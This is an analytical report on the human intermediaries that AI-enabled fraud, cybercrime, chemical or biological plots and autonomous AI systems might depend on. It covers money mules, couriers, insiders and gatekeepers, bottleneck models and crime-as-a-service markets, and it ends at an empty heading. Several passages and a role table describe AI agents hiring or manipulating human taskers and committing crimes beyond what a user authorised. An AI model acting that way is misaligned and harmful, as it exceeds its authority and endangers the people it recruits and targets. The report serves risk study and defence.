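# The roles of human intermediaries in AI misuse and autonomous-AI harm

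## Who are the human intermediaries in AI-enabled harm?

Many harms that AI might help cause still depend on human intermediaries, people who neither plan the harm nor suffer it. They may lend a bank account, collect a parcel, buy equipment or work at a laboratory bench. A fraud in Singapore in March 2025 involved at least one such intermediary.

The finance director of a multinational company received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as its chief financial officer. A supposed lawyer then called him about a confidential restructuring, and the fraudsters had him sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day he joined a Zoom meeting where the fraudsters used deepfakes (AI-generated video or audio that resembles real people) to impersonate the chief executive and others. On 26 March he sent just over US$499,000 to a corporate account the fraudsters had named. According to the Singapore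 Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025), this was a money mule account, and more than US$494,000 went straight from it to Hong Kong. The fraudsters then asked for another US$1.4 million. The director alerted his bank, and a day later the Hong Kong police withheld the money sent there.

Software produced the faces in that meeting, but a person whom the police did not name was behind the company account. It is less clear how much of the remaining work AI did, because the term "deepfake" is used broadly. In a later case, the Singapore Police Force (2026) said that a Zoom call showing government leaders was made with deepfake technology. The victim paid at least S$4.9 million after the call. Reporters who analysed the full recording for CNA's *Dissected* found that it was almost entirely real footage with doctored sound, and that much of the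 footage came from little-watched YouTube clips.

### Principals, pathways and uplift

A **human intermediary** is a person who carries out a step in a harmful plan for someone else, knowingly or not. The **principal** is the person, group, state or autonomous AI system that directs the plan. In the Singapore fraud, the principal was whoever arranged the calls and controlled the account. The finance director ordered the transfer, but he was on the victim's side.

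"Principal" has nearly opposite meanings in agency law and criminal law. In agency law, the principal delegates a task to someone else, as a landlord does to an estate agent. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) explains that in criminal law the principal is the person who commits the act, and the planner who induced them to do it is an accessory. The agency sense is more useful for tracing a plan from the planner to the people who carry it out.

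A person whom an AI encourages to cause harm is not always an intermediary. Krook recounts the English prosecution of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in December 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot encouraged him, and police later found him on royal grounds with a crossbow and arrested him. Krook argues that a human who had written the chatbot's replies would probably be guilty as an accessory. But the chatbot did not direct Chail. He had the aim and acted on it himself, so he was the principal and the plan had no intermediary.

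A **pathway** is the series of steps that leads from a person's intention or an AI system's goal to harm. In the Singapore case, the fraudsters had to pick a target, persuade him, receive the money, move it abroad and turn it into something they could spend, though the police acted before that last step. The police reported AI use only in the persuasion step.

**Uplift** is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the other means they have. Loss totals don't measure it, because they don't show what the same criminals would have taken without AI. The Standard's *'20 minutes of terror'* reports an FBI figure of over US$893 million for Americans' losses to AI-enabled hoaxes in 2025. That is about 4 percent of the US$20.8 billion in total losses for the year reported in El País' *Falsos ‘call centers’ saquean como nunca a los estadounidenses* (2026). Fraudsters also managed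 before AI. Stefano Zanetti led a scheme that persuaded elderly Americans that a grandchild needed bail money. The Justice Department's *Canadian Man Sentenced to More Than 15-and-a-Half Years in Prison* (2026) says call centres found the victims and three-man crews travelled to Pittsburgh in 2021 and 2022 to collect the cash, and it describes no use of AI. Zanetti accepted responsibility for losses of US$1.5 million to US$3.5 million.

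### Six roles, and the gatekeeper

Most intermediaries fill one of six roles.

- A *procurement agent* is a person or front company that buys goods or services so that the real user stays hidden. The supplier sees an ordinary customer, and the agent may not know what the purchase is for.
- A *lab contractor* does bench work for a paying client, such as making, growing or testing something. Contractors sell skill as well as labour, and they may see only one piece of the client's project.
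- A *money mule* receives and passes on criminal money, usually through their own bank account. The work takes no technical knowledge, because the criminals tell the mule which banks to visit and how much to withdraw, as the FBI's *Money Mules* notice explains.
- A *courier* carries cash, goods or material from one place to another. The FDIC OIG, the watchdog of the US bank-deposit insurer, warns of couriers who collect cash or gold from fraud victims in person, sometimes posing as police or bank officials.
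- An *insider* has legitimate access to an organisation and uses it for an outsider or for a plot of their own. The Justice Department alleges, for instance, that senior staff of a telecommunications company kept a departed employee on the books for almost five years and took the salary.
- An *account holder* is a person whose verified identity stands behind an account that someone else uses. A Singapore court jailed one such man, Rian Rahim, who had agreed to help set up a company that would supposedly import toys, and whose story is in CNA's *Japanese firm transferred S$6 million in email impersonation scam* (2026).

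Mules and account holders are easy to confuse because one person often does both jobs. The roles were separate in the case of Tan Kian Hoa, described in CNA's *Malaysian who accessed 17 Singapore bank accounts for syndicate* (2026). Tan reported for work at a site in Johor Bahru, across the border in Malaysia, where phones loaded with login details for Singapore accounts were waiting for him. He operated the accounts, which were evidently in other people's names.

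A **gatekeeper** is different from all of these, because the principal wants this person's approval, not their labour. Bank clerks, suppliers' compliance officers and software maintainers are gatekeepers, as was the finance director in Singapore. A plan may have to get past several gatekeepers in a row, and one attempt in a much larger case failed for this reason. In an indictment unsealed in November 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with stealing about US$129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. An employee at one target, a New York investment bank, authorised a payment of about US$2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it before the money left, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud*.

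### What intermediaries know

A *knowing* intermediary understands the harm they serve, a *deceived* one believes a false story about it, and a *coerced* one acts under threat. The same errand can involve more than one type, as in a July 2025 fraud in Pennsylvania that used a deceived driver and a knowing recipient. Fraudsters persuaded an elderly man to hand US$10,000 to a rideshare driver at his house. By the time they demanded US$12,000 more, his family had contacted the state police. The police let a driver collect a dummy package, stopped the car, established that the driver knew nothing about the fraud, and allowed the delivery to continue. Elvys Nicanor Nunez Valerio, who took the package in Harrisburg, later pleaded guilty to a money-laundering conspiracy, according to Townhall's *Illegal Alien Pleads Guilty in Grandparent Scam Money Laundering Case* (2026).

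Deceived intermediaries can also be harmed. In Ohio, fraudsters sent an Uber driver, Lo-Letha Hall, to pick up a supposed package from a man they were trying to rob. He thought she was one of them and shot her dead, according to authorities cited in ABC News' *What we know about the shooting of an Uber driver in Ohio*.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether an intermediary was knowing or deceived. The FBI sorts money mules into unwitting, witting and complicit. Witting mules ignore warning signs, sometimes after bank staff have cautioned them. Such wilful blindness is closer to knowing than to deceived, but witting mules generally start out unwitting, so the same person may have been deceived when they first did the same work. People also lie about what they knew. The Justice Department (2026) reported that a courier named Mohammed, who had collected about US$1.7 million in gold and cash from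 victims, told the officers who arrested him that he was a victim too, but the jury rejected that claim.

Coercion can also begin after a mule has started the job. The FBI warns that criminals may threaten mules and their families with violence if they try to stop, so someone who took the job willingly or by mistake may continue out of fear.

A person's knowledge affects their guilt, though how much is debatable. Krook, writing mainly about English law, expects that liability will usually depend on knowledge, because someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is an innocent agent. But the FBI warns Americans that even unwitting money mules can face prison, a fine or community service.

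### What they supply

Intermediaries can also be sorted by what they provide to the principal. Couriers mostly provide *physical labor*, lab contractors provide *skill*, insiders provide *access*, account holders provide *legal identity*, and money mules provide *money transfers*. A procurement agent also provides legal identity, by acting as a buyer the seller will accept.

Intermediaries often supply several of these at once. Boston 25 News' *Dominican national extradited to US for role in elder fraud ring* reports prosecutors' account of a ring that telephoned elderly Americans from the Dominican Republic and had over 400 victims, whose average age was 84. One caller played the grandchild and another the grandchild's lawyer. "Runners" in the United States supplied both hands and money movement by collecting the cash and paying it into bank accounts. Gerardo Heriberto Nuñez Nuñez allegedly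 provided the accounts, which were in the names of purported businesses, and took a fee of roughly 8 to 10 percent for getting the proceeds to the Dominican Republic. In El País's account of the ring, some victims gave their cash to Lyft drivers who had no idea what they were carrying, so what an intermediary supplies is very weak evidence of what they know.

### The roles across four pathways

The same role involves different work in different plans. The entries below show where a role could come in and are not a record of cases.

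| Role | Cybercrime and fraud | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement agent | Buys devices or services under another name | Buys materials or equipment for a hidden user | Buys materials or equipment for a hidden user | Buys hardware or computing power for a system that cannot appear as the customer |
| Lab contractor | Seldom any part | Makes or tests a substance on commission | Grows or tests material on commission | Does bench work that the system specifies |
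| Money mule | Passes on stolen money | Passes on funds so that payments do not lead back to the principal | Passes on funds so that payments do not lead back to the principal | Receives and spends money for the system |
| Courier | Collects cash, gold or parcels | Moves material or equipment | Moves samples or equipment | Fetches or delivers whatever the system needs moved |
| Insider | Opens a network, a payroll or a payment system | Diverts material or information from a plant | Diverts material or information from a laboratory | Gives the system access, or helps it keep running |
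| Account holder | Lends a bank, phone or platform account | Lends standing as an approved customer | Lends standing as an approved customer | Provides the verified identity that a service demands |
| Gatekeeper | Approves a payment, a login or a software change | Clears an order | Clears an order | Grants permissions, releases funds or accepts code |

A role is a bottleneck if a shortage of people to fill it limits how much harm the whole pathway can do. Whether any of these roles is a bottleneck depends on how hard it is to fill or to do without.

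### How AI can change a role

AI can do a human intermediary's job, though perhaps only part of it. Telephone impostors once needed a talent for mimicry, which voice-cloning software can now replace. In the US$129 million case, prosecutors say AI reproduced the chief executives' voices and sometimes their faces, but that one of the accused, Jacob Soall, mostly played the British lawyers himself and kept a handwritten script for the role (Help Net Security, *Trio accused of using deepfake CEOs and bogus lawyers to scam businesses*, 2026).

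AI can also find a person and direct them, a possibility Krook examines. Krook argues that an AI agent (a system that pursues goals with limited human supervision) can already commission physical work if it has a user's card details and a login to a freelance marketplace such as Fiverr or Upwork. Some marketplaces are built for AI agents to hire people. The agent would write the messages, fill in the forms and release the payment. The person hired, whom Krook calls a tasker, would provide a physical presence, a driving licence and human senses, and might never learn what the job was part of.

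AI can also make the human's step unnecessary. Suppose a gang plans to bribe an employee for access to a company's network, and an AI system then finds a flaw that lets the gang in from outside. The gang no longer needs the insider, even though nobody has automated the insider's job.

These effects change the demand for people in different ways. When software does the job or a new method removes the step, the principal has *replaced the role*, and no human fills it any longer. When AI recruits and instructs somebody, the role remains, and the principal has at most found it easier to *replace the person* with someone else. Software can also replace only part of a role. It could in principle take over the logging in that Tan did in Johor Bahru and still leave a need for the names on the accounts.

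### Misuse and autonomy

In **misuse**, a person directs the AI towards harm, whereas in **autonomy** the AI pursues a goal that nobody authorised. Every fraud case above either is misuse or involves no AI.

Some writers use "autonomous" differently. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do unaided, has published an example protocol for evaluating risks from autonomous AI. It covers systems that can carry out substantial harmful tasks from start to finish without humans being the bottleneck, either with nobody else involved or by "hiring or manipulating humans". METR adds that the instigator can be a human who steals a model and sets it to work. METR's term therefore describes who does the work, while the distinction between misuse and autonomy depends on whose goal the work serves. A stolen model that runs an entire fraud on a thief's orders is autonomous in METR's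 sense but counts as misuse under that distinction. METR's protocol leaves out AI that only advises, for example by enabling more people to create an engineered pandemic. That is also misuse, but people do all the physical work.

Krook's scenarios include both misuse and autonomous harm. In one, a user instructs a team of AI agents to commit a crime and the agents hire human taskers, which is misuse with a long chain of command. In another, a user asks for something lawful and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. This is autonomous harm because the user authorised the objective but not the crime, even if the system had no harmful goal. Krook also considers an anonymous user whose intentions nobody can establish, so the case can't be classified. Taskers usually can't tell the two categories apart either, because an offer of work would look much the same whether it came from a criminal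 or a wayward program.

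## How can a bottleneck role be told from an easily filled one?

A courier's job can be impossible to automate and still easy to fill. Software can't collect an envelope of cash from a pensioner's house, but the fraudsters in Pennsylvania could use any rideshare driver to do it. They booked one ride to collect the first payment and another when they wanted a second.

A role is a bottleneck if only a person can do the job, suitable people are hard to find quickly, and the plan does less harm while the job is vacant or understaffed. Rideshare driving is not a bottleneck role because drivers are easy to find. A rare specialist's role may not be one either, if the principal already has more of her time than it can use.

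Whether a gang has replaced the role or only the person also affects how the plan can be stopped. If software now does the job, arresting the people who used to do it won't disrupt the plan. If the gang has only found a faster way to hire, it still depends on a supply of willing people, which police, banks and employers can reduce.

### Crimes repeated many times

Most fraud is a process that criminals run over and over. Suppose step *i* of the process can handle c_i cases a month, and every case has to pass through all *n* steps. The most that the whole pathway can complete in a month is the smallest of these capacities:

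output = min(c_1, c_2, ..., c_n)

Economists call this a Leontief structure, after Wassily Leontief. In such a structure, extra capacity at one step can't make up for a shortage at another.

A phishing gang tricks people into revealing their bank logins. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the gang steals 10,000 logins a month and has 50 mule accounts, each of which can receive 4 transfers a month before the bank becomes suspicious. Each theft uses one login and one transfer. The gang's couriers can collect the cash from 600 thefts a month.

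| Change | Logins | Transfers the mule accounts can take | Thefts the couriers can handle | Completed cash-outs | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 | Mule accounts |
| Twice the logins | 20,000 | 200 | 600 | 200 | Mule accounts |
| Twice the mule accounts | 10,000 | 400 | 600 | 400 | Mule accounts |
| Four times the mule accounts | 10,000 | 800 | 600 | 600 | Couriers |
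| Four times the mule accounts, twice the couriers | 10,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | Mule accounts |

At the starting point, the gang leaves 9,800 of its 10,000 stolen logins unused, so an AI system that stole more for free would not add any cash-outs. Recruiting mules adds cash-outs until the couriers become the bottleneck. With enough couriers, the gang would need 2,500 mule accounts before the supply of stolen logins limited it.

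Automating a step other than the bottleneck can still help the gang in two ways. If AI picked out the 200 victims with the largest balances, the gang would steal more with the same number of cash-outs. The model doesn't capture this gain because it counts cases rather than money. Automation also saves wages, which the gang could spend on recruiting mules. But both gains depend on what happens at the bottleneck.

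A gang can also increase a step's capacity without hiring more people to do it. Leukfeldt, Kruisbergen and colleagues (2020) report in *Organized Financial Cybercrime*, a review of research on these networks, that gangs sometimes recruit bank employees who can raise withdrawal and credit limits. With higher limits, a gang needs fewer mule accounts to cash out the same sum, so its bottleneck may become finding such an insider.

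The gang also has to replace the mules it loses to arrest or account closure. If it recruits 50 account holders a month and each account lasts a month, it has about 50 working accounts at any time. If the bank closes accounts after two weeks, the same recruiting sustains only 25 accounts and 100 cash-outs a month. Whether a role is scarce therefore depends on how fast the gang loses people as well as how fast it finds them.

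Some economists use "bottleneck" in a different sense. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition, in which a task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that task, or the value of doing a little more of it, also grows without limit. By that definition every step in the phishing example is a bottleneck, since unlimited cash-outs would need unlimited logins, mule accounts and couriers. The definition identifies tasks a process can never do without, but finding out who is holding a gang back this month requires comparing capacities. The paper also assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, so it can't be used as evidence that they are.

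Comparing steps one at a time can also mislead about which ones AI will take over. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a firm whose production is a sequence of steps with a Leontief structure. The firm can give a run of neighbouring steps to AI as a single chain. The cheapest chain may include a step that humans do better, presumably because handing the work to a person and back costs more than the human's advantage is worth. Demirer and colleagues also find that, in existing patterns of automation, AI is more likely to carry out a step when it carries out the neighbouring ones. They study lawful production, but a human role between two automated steps may be less secure in a criminal pathway too.

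### Plots that have to work once

A chemical or biological attack is usually a single project, and the number of cases a step can handle each month hardly matters. What matters is whether every step works. If p_i is the probability that step *i* succeeds once the earlier steps have succeeded, the probability that the whole plot succeeds is

P = p_1 × p_2 × ... × p_n

Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. P cannot exceed the probability at the weakest step.

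Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a plot has five steps, four with a 90 percent chance of success and one with a 10 percent chance. P is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 6.6 percent. Making all four strong steps certain raises P only to 10 percent, while doubling the weak step's chance to 20 percent raises it to about 13 percent. Doubling any of the probabilities would double P, but a step that already works 90 percent of the time has almost no room to improve.

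If the plotters can retry the weak step, they are much more likely to succeed. The chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Ten attempts at a 10 percent step succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time, which raises the plot's chance of success in the example from 6.6 percent to about 43 percent. Replacing a person can give the plotters another attempt, so losing one technician doesn't stop a plotter who can hire another.

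The formula for repeated attempts holds only under two conditions. The attempts have to be independent, which they aren't if they fail for the same reason, so ten technicians following the same wrong instructions are no better than one. The plotters also have to be able to try again after each failure. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success and a 10 percent chance of ending the plot, for example because it uses up irreplaceable material or the person hired goes to the police. Then the chance of ever getting past the step is 10 / (10 + 10), or 50 percent, however many times the plotters are willing to try, and the chance that the whole plot succeeds is at most about 33 percent.

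AI could help with a one-off plot by improving a person's chance of completing the weak step, making extra attempts easier, or finding a method that avoids that step. Improving a step that already works would help much less.

### What makes a role scarce

Six properties make a role hard to fill: rare skill, authorised access, verified identity, presence at a particular place, trust built up over time, and exposure to arrest.

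*Rare skill* limits how many people could do the job. Online criminal forums make specialists easier to find and so, in theory, easier to replace. But Leukfeldt and colleagues note that only a very small share of forums have a high degree of technical expertise, and that groups sometimes work with the same specialist for a long time. They leave open how replaceable the most skilled specialists are. A long working relationship could mean that nobody else is good enough, or only that switching is inconvenient.

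*Authorised access* comes with a particular post, so a gang that needs someone to raise limits at one bank can't use an equally competent clerk from another. Nearly every adult has a *verified identity*, but each identity supports only so many accounts before it attracts attention. A role that depends on identity is therefore often open to anybody, but the principal has to keep refilling it.

*Presence at a place* limits a role to people who are there or can get there. This can apply even to work that looks entirely digital. In the phishing and banking-malware cases that Leukfeldt and colleagues review, mules have to hold accounts in the victim's country, because banks notice and stop unusual transfers abroad. A principal who can recruit from anywhere may still need someone in that country.

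*Trust* is hard to build quickly. Closed forums may ask newcomers to prove that they are already criminals, for example by supplying stolen card data, and many forums publish reviews of sellers. These methods can fail, since the Dutch police took over the Hansa market in 2017 and even a marketplace with a good reputation can be run by the police. Most of the networks that Leukfeldt and colleagues describe had a fairly stable core of members, who had often known one another offline. An AI system could write to a thousand strangers in an afternoon, but they would not have known it long enough to trust it in the same way.

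*Exposure to arrest* discourages people from taking a job and removes those who take it. It is easy to overestimate this effect, because criminal groups can recruit again. In 2020 the French, British and Dutch authorities made more than 800 arrests in Operation Venetic. Van Elteren, Vasconcelos and Lees (2025) point out in *The Paradox of Intervention* that UK drug markets quickly rebounded to record levels. That is some evidence that the trade could replace the people it lost, though market totals don't show which roles took longest to refill.

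A study of Dutch police intelligence from 2006 to 2023 found that traders were the most common role in criminal networks, while specialists such as electricians were much rarer. A rare role is not necessarily hard to fill, because a network may need only one person for it, and the Netherlands has plenty of electricians. The shortage, if there is one, is of electricians who will work for a criminal network and keep quiet. Individuals held between one and nine roles, so one arrest can leave several roles vacant, but a colleague may also be able to step in.

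A role can also be a bottleneck because it requires several common properties in one person. Many people can use a bench pipette, many have access to some restricted building, and many would break the law for money, but a principal who needs someone with all three properties has far fewer people to recruit from.

One sign that a role is easy to fill is that criminals can buy it as a standard service. *Plug and Prey?*, a study of online anonymous markets, describes how buying from specialised suppliers lowers the barriers for aspiring criminals, and examines which parts of the work can be bought this way. Rolf van Wegberg's doctoral research found that many barriers remain and that the fear of criminals easily buying whatever they need is unfounded, according to TU Delft's *Cybercriminals don’t simply buy their technology off the shelf*.

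### Criminal gangs as start-ups

The capacity model describes one gang at one moment, whereas *Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) describes how a type of cybercrime begins, grows and stops growing, treating the criminals as entrepreneurs. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) summarises the *Silicon den* model in six stages.

1. *Preconditions* have to exist before anyone can commit the crime. Phishing for bank logins needs online banking.
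2. *Barriers to entry* keep most people from starting. They include skills and resources that a newcomer lacks.
3. *Pathways to scale* are the ways in which a working trick can become a business, and entrepreneurs compete to find them.
4. *Bottlenecks* stop the business from growing further along a pathway.
5. *Absent or frustrated defenders* allow the crime to continue. Growth depends on banks, police and platforms failing to respond well.
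6. *Saturation* sets a hard limit, for example when criminals compete for the same resources.

According to the researchers' own summary on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, criminals also have trouble raising money. A malware gang has no venture capital and can't sell shares, so it has to pay for new products out of its profits. The researchers compare this to running a technology start-up with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A legitimate firm could borrow to widen a bottleneck, whereas a gang may have to wait until it has earned enough.

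For human roles, the useful part of the model is how it separates barriers, bottlenecks and saturation. A gang may need a malware writer only once, since it can use the same program on every victim, so the writer is a barrier to entry. Mules are a possible bottleneck because the gang needs more of them for every increase in volume. If AI can write the malware, more gangs can start, but each still has to find mules. Saturation occurs when adding gangs no longer adds cash-outs. To use invented numbers again, if all the gangs recruit from the same 500 people, at 4 transfers a month each, they can complete at most 2,000 cash-outs a month between them, whether there are ten gangs or a hundred.

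Dull work can limit a cybercrime business's growth as much as skilled work can. Hughes and colleagues name the "boring" logistics of administration, cashing out and managing customers as a key barrier to scale for many of these businesses, especially when police and infrastructure providers make this work harder. Such work may need little skill, and *Crime is boring* describes cybercriminals outsourcing tedious maintenance jobs to poorly paid contractors. The low pay suggests that each contractor is easy to replace, but a gang still has to find, supervise and pay more of them as it grows. Automating these jobs could therefore matter more than automating the hacking.

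Large-scale automation would probably move the bottleneck too. Hughes and colleagues sketch a hypothetical future in which criminals can buy a whole gang's work as a package of AI agents. They expect this to reduce the need for human labour but not eliminate it, and to create immediate competition for infected computers, hosting and payment infrastructure in some kinds of cybercrime.

### Limits of the models

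Hardly anyone has measured the capacities that the first model requires. Police files list only the mules who were identified, and nobody knows how many people gangs tried and failed to recruit. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closest to a systematic attempt in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), where they looked for bottlenecks in seven typical kinds of cyberattack. They used a large set of incident records and asked experts to estimate how much time, effort and knowledge each phase of past attacks took relative to the others, and how easily it could be scaled up. They acknowledge that these estimates are subjective and depend on context.

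Rodriguez and colleagues also define a bottleneck differently from this report, as a stage that presents significant hurdles to the attacker. A difficult stage is not necessarily the one that limits output. Finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, but an attacker may then be able to use it against many targets. If the same attacker can launder the proceeds of only three attacks, finding flaws more easily won't let them profit from a fourth.

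A principal can also respond to a blocked step by changing the method. Thieves who can't get mule accounts can sometimes use stolen balances to buy goods or bitcoin directly, as Leukfeldt and colleagues describe. In the capacity model, the capacities of alternative methods for the same step add together. If the phishing gang could turn another 100 logins a month into resaleable goods, its output would be 300, and closing every mule account would cut it to 100 instead of zero. Any estimate of a role's importance therefore depends on the best method that doesn't use it, which criminals may not look for until they are forced to.

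Research on police crackdowns finds the same kind of adaptation among people. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Could police crackdowns actually help criminal networks* (2025), a network that loses key members often reorganises into smaller, more specialised groups that are harder to see. Simulations by van Elteren and colleagues suggest that arresting the people who connect different parts of a network reduces crime at first, but the effect fades. In *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks*, Duxbury and Haynie (2020) simulated a darknet drug market using records of 16,847 exchanges between 7,295 users. Removing the most important users worked on a large scale, but when the simulated attack reached only a small part of the market, removing many weakly connected users deterred more trade. These results come from models built on real data, and experiments on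 real networks are rare. According to *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), data-based knowledge of what works is very limited because the networks operate in secret.

The same role can also be a bottleneck under one formula but not the other. A step that fails nine times in ten may barely affect a phishing gang with thousands of spare logins, because the gang can start more cases. The same step could ruin a plot that gets one try. A specialist who can finish only one job a year would be enough for a single attack but far too slow for a mass fraud.

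Some crimes need both formulas. In the US$129 million impersonation case, the accused allegedly targeted a limited number of large companies, each requiring elaborate preparation. The expected number of successes in such a crime is N × P, where N is the number of targets the gang has enough people to pursue and P is its chance of success with each one. More callers would raise N, and a more convincing voice might raise P. The gang had already used its callers' time on the New York bank when the bank's back office stopped the payment.

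## How is work divided in crime-as-a-service?

**Crime-as-a-service** is the market in which criminals sell one another specialised parts of a crime. A gang that can't do one step itself can often pay someone else to do it, provided someone is selling that service.

### From lone hackers to specialists

In the 1980s and early 1990s, computer crime was the work of a few skilled people who built their own tools and tried to break into company and government networks, often successfully. Hughes and colleagues compare the larger underground of the later 1990s to a craft, in which apprentices ran experienced hackers' tools with little idea of how the tools worked.

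The first online criminal businesses did nearly everything themselves. A spammer in the 1990s sent the emails and chose, stored and shipped the products, according to *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015). By 2015, someone advertising replica handbags on Twitter could buy fake accounts from a merchant, who paid other people to disguise the connections and pass the sign-up checks. An "affiliate programme" ran the shop, charged the customer's card and had the manufacturer deliver the bag. The spammer only had to bring in buyers, and such programmes paid spammers 30 to 50 percent of each sale.

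Because programmes paid affiliates on commission, they could cheaply sign up thousands of almost anyone who applied, most of whom might sell nothing, and pay only the few who were good at advertising. Affiliates could work for several programmes at once and move on if one collapsed.

According to Hughes and colleagues, sellers shifted from tools to services because the early tools were hard to use. Buyers needed help setting them up and running them, so a second market developed for customer support. As the tools improved, producers found it more profitable to sell access and support together. A few low-paid employees with almost no technical skill could then run some of these services.

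Malware also suits being sold as a service because it loses its value unless somebody keeps changing it, as security companies learn to recognise it and victims update their software. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) gives the 2022 prices of RedLine, an "infostealer" that copies passwords and other data from infected computers. It cost US$125 to US$200 a month, or US$1,000 for a lifetime subscription to an improved version. The lifetime price equalled five to eight monthly payments, so the seller probably didn't expect most customers to stay for years.

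### The suppliers behind a ransomware attack

Ransomware is malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, though attackers increasingly threaten to publish stolen data instead. Its division of labour came from fake antivirus software. Thomas and colleagues recount that some of the largest fake antivirus programmes took more than US$130 million between 2008 and 2010. The operators supplied the software and processed card payments, while affiliates got it onto people's computers. The business stopped abruptly in 2011, when police, banks and researchers froze the payments and dismantled a network of infected computers that had been spreading the software. CryptoLocker, an early ransomware success, took bitcoin and prepaid vouchers, so its operators didn't need a card processor.

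A ransomware attack today may involve six kinds of supplier, though one group can fill several of the roles.

The *developer* writes and maintains the malware and takes a share of each ransom. The same program can serve any number of attackers, and each additional one requires little from the developer beyond support. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), its latest assessment of internet organised crime, counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025. Europol also found overlaps between brands, so there are fewer independent developers than brands. According to Clubic's *Le rapport choc d'Europol sur la cybercriminalité en 2026* (2026), groups that the police dismantle change their name and pick up hacking tools circulating online.

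The *seller of initial access* finds ways into victims' networks and sells them to attackers. One seller can supply many attackers, but usually can't sell the same way in twice, because the first attack alerts the victim. The seller therefore has to keep finding new victims.

The *affiliate* rents the malware, buys the access, runs the attack and keeps the rest of the ransom. An affiliate can work with more than one brand, but each attack takes time. Europol reports that ransomware groups are adding AI features and more customisable branding to attract affiliates. If the groups have to compete for affiliates, good affiliates are probably harder to find than malware.

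The *hosting provider* rents servers to criminal gangs and ignores complaints and takedown orders against them. One provider can serve many gangs. Europol describes servers that are sublet several times across different countries, which slows down investigators. Some gangs now run their own hardware instead of renting.

The *negotiator* bargains with the victim in return for a fee or a cut, though sometimes the affiliate does this instead. Europol lists cold calls among the ways gangs pressure victims. Every victim needs a separate conversation, so one negotiator can handle only a few at a time.

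The *launderer* charges for making the ransom hard to trace. Mixing services do this by pooling many customers' cryptocurrency, and they work better with more customers. Police shut down the mixing service Cryptomixer in November 2025, after it had mixed over €1.3 billion in bitcoin since 2016 for ransomware groups, dark-web markets and others. Changing cryptocurrency into cash is less automated, and Europol calls the desks that do it a critical physical service.

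The developer, the host and the mixer can take on more clients with little extra work, while affiliates and negotiators sell their time. In the capacity model, affiliates and negotiators are therefore more likely to limit how many attacks a gang can complete. Arresting a developer, host or mixer affects more gangs at once.

### The suppliers behind a fraud

Online investment fraud has a similar structure. Europol describes marketing affiliates who place fraudulent advertisements on large online platforms and supply fraudsters with huge numbers of potential victims. Call-centre staff then deal with the victims individually, although AI voice bots increasingly do the first screening.

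Fraudsters also need phone numbers and online accounts that don't lead back to them, and one supplier can serve a very large number of fraudsters. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvian nationals who, according to Europol, ran 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards. Their customers had used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts for fraud, extortion and migrant smuggling. Such businesses still depend on some physical work, because associates have to travel to countries where they can buy SIM cards in bulk and then smuggle the cards to the devices.

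The trade in stolen card data had specialized in much the same way years earlier. In testimony to the US Congress, Christin (2018) described people whose only role was to divide stolen data into lots for resale, and others who sold mule services or money-laundering tutorials without handling the data.

### Manual work for sale

Some of the cheapest services on the market relied on people doing repetitive tasks by hand. Websites use CAPTCHAs, tests meant to tell humans from bots, to stop programs from opening accounts in bulk. One seller of CAPTCHA-solving software advertised a success rate of 25 to 30 percent on Hotmail's tests and about 50 percent on Yahoo's. Motoyama and colleagues, as summarised by Thomas and colleagues, argued that keeping such software working cost more than paying people to solve the tests.

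Motoyama and colleagues found at least eight services that passed CAPTCHA images to workers in China, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Ukraine and Vietnam. The services charged US$1 to US$20 per thousand CAPTCHAs, and the leading ones charged US$1 or US$2. One claimed more than 98 percent accuracy. They estimated that even the most active workers made as little as US$47.32 a month. At US$1 per thousand, a worker who kept the full price would have had to solve more than 47,000 CAPTCHAs to earn that.

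People solved CAPTCHAs because software did it badly, but these workers were not a bottleneck, since almost anyone could do the job and sellers could easily replace them. Thomas and colleagues argue that CAPTCHAs still slowed abuse to the pace at which workers could solve them, and that even a tiny fee for solving them made schemes that earned almost nothing per account unprofitable.

Some merchants specialized in registering accounts. They paid for CAPTCHA solving, disguised connections and phone verification, then sold the accounts by the thousand. Thomas and colleagues found prices of US$4 to US$30 for a thousand Hotmail accounts and US$80 to US$500 for a thousand phone-verified Google accounts. Phone verification raised the price because it required working numbers, most of which came from SIM cards in poorer countries. The researchers didn't know whether people entered the codes by hand,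 but they found advertisements for hardware that helped workers swap the cards.

Other people wrote for spammers. Motoyama and colleagues examined a year of job requests on a mainstream freelancing site and found many from spammers who wanted English articles of 250 to 500 words containing particular keywords. Writers took on 10 to 50 articles at a time for US$2 to US$4 each. Chinese sites paid about US$0.25 for similar work and had more than 170,000 workers between them. These were ordinary marketplaces, and a writer might not have known who the client was.

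Answering victims was largely manual work too. One research team built an automated decoy that replied to advance-fee fraudsters, who promise a large sum in return for a small upfront payment. The fraudsters answered within a day or two, during Nigerian working hours, which suggests that the workforce was largely human.

### How much could criminals buy ready-made?

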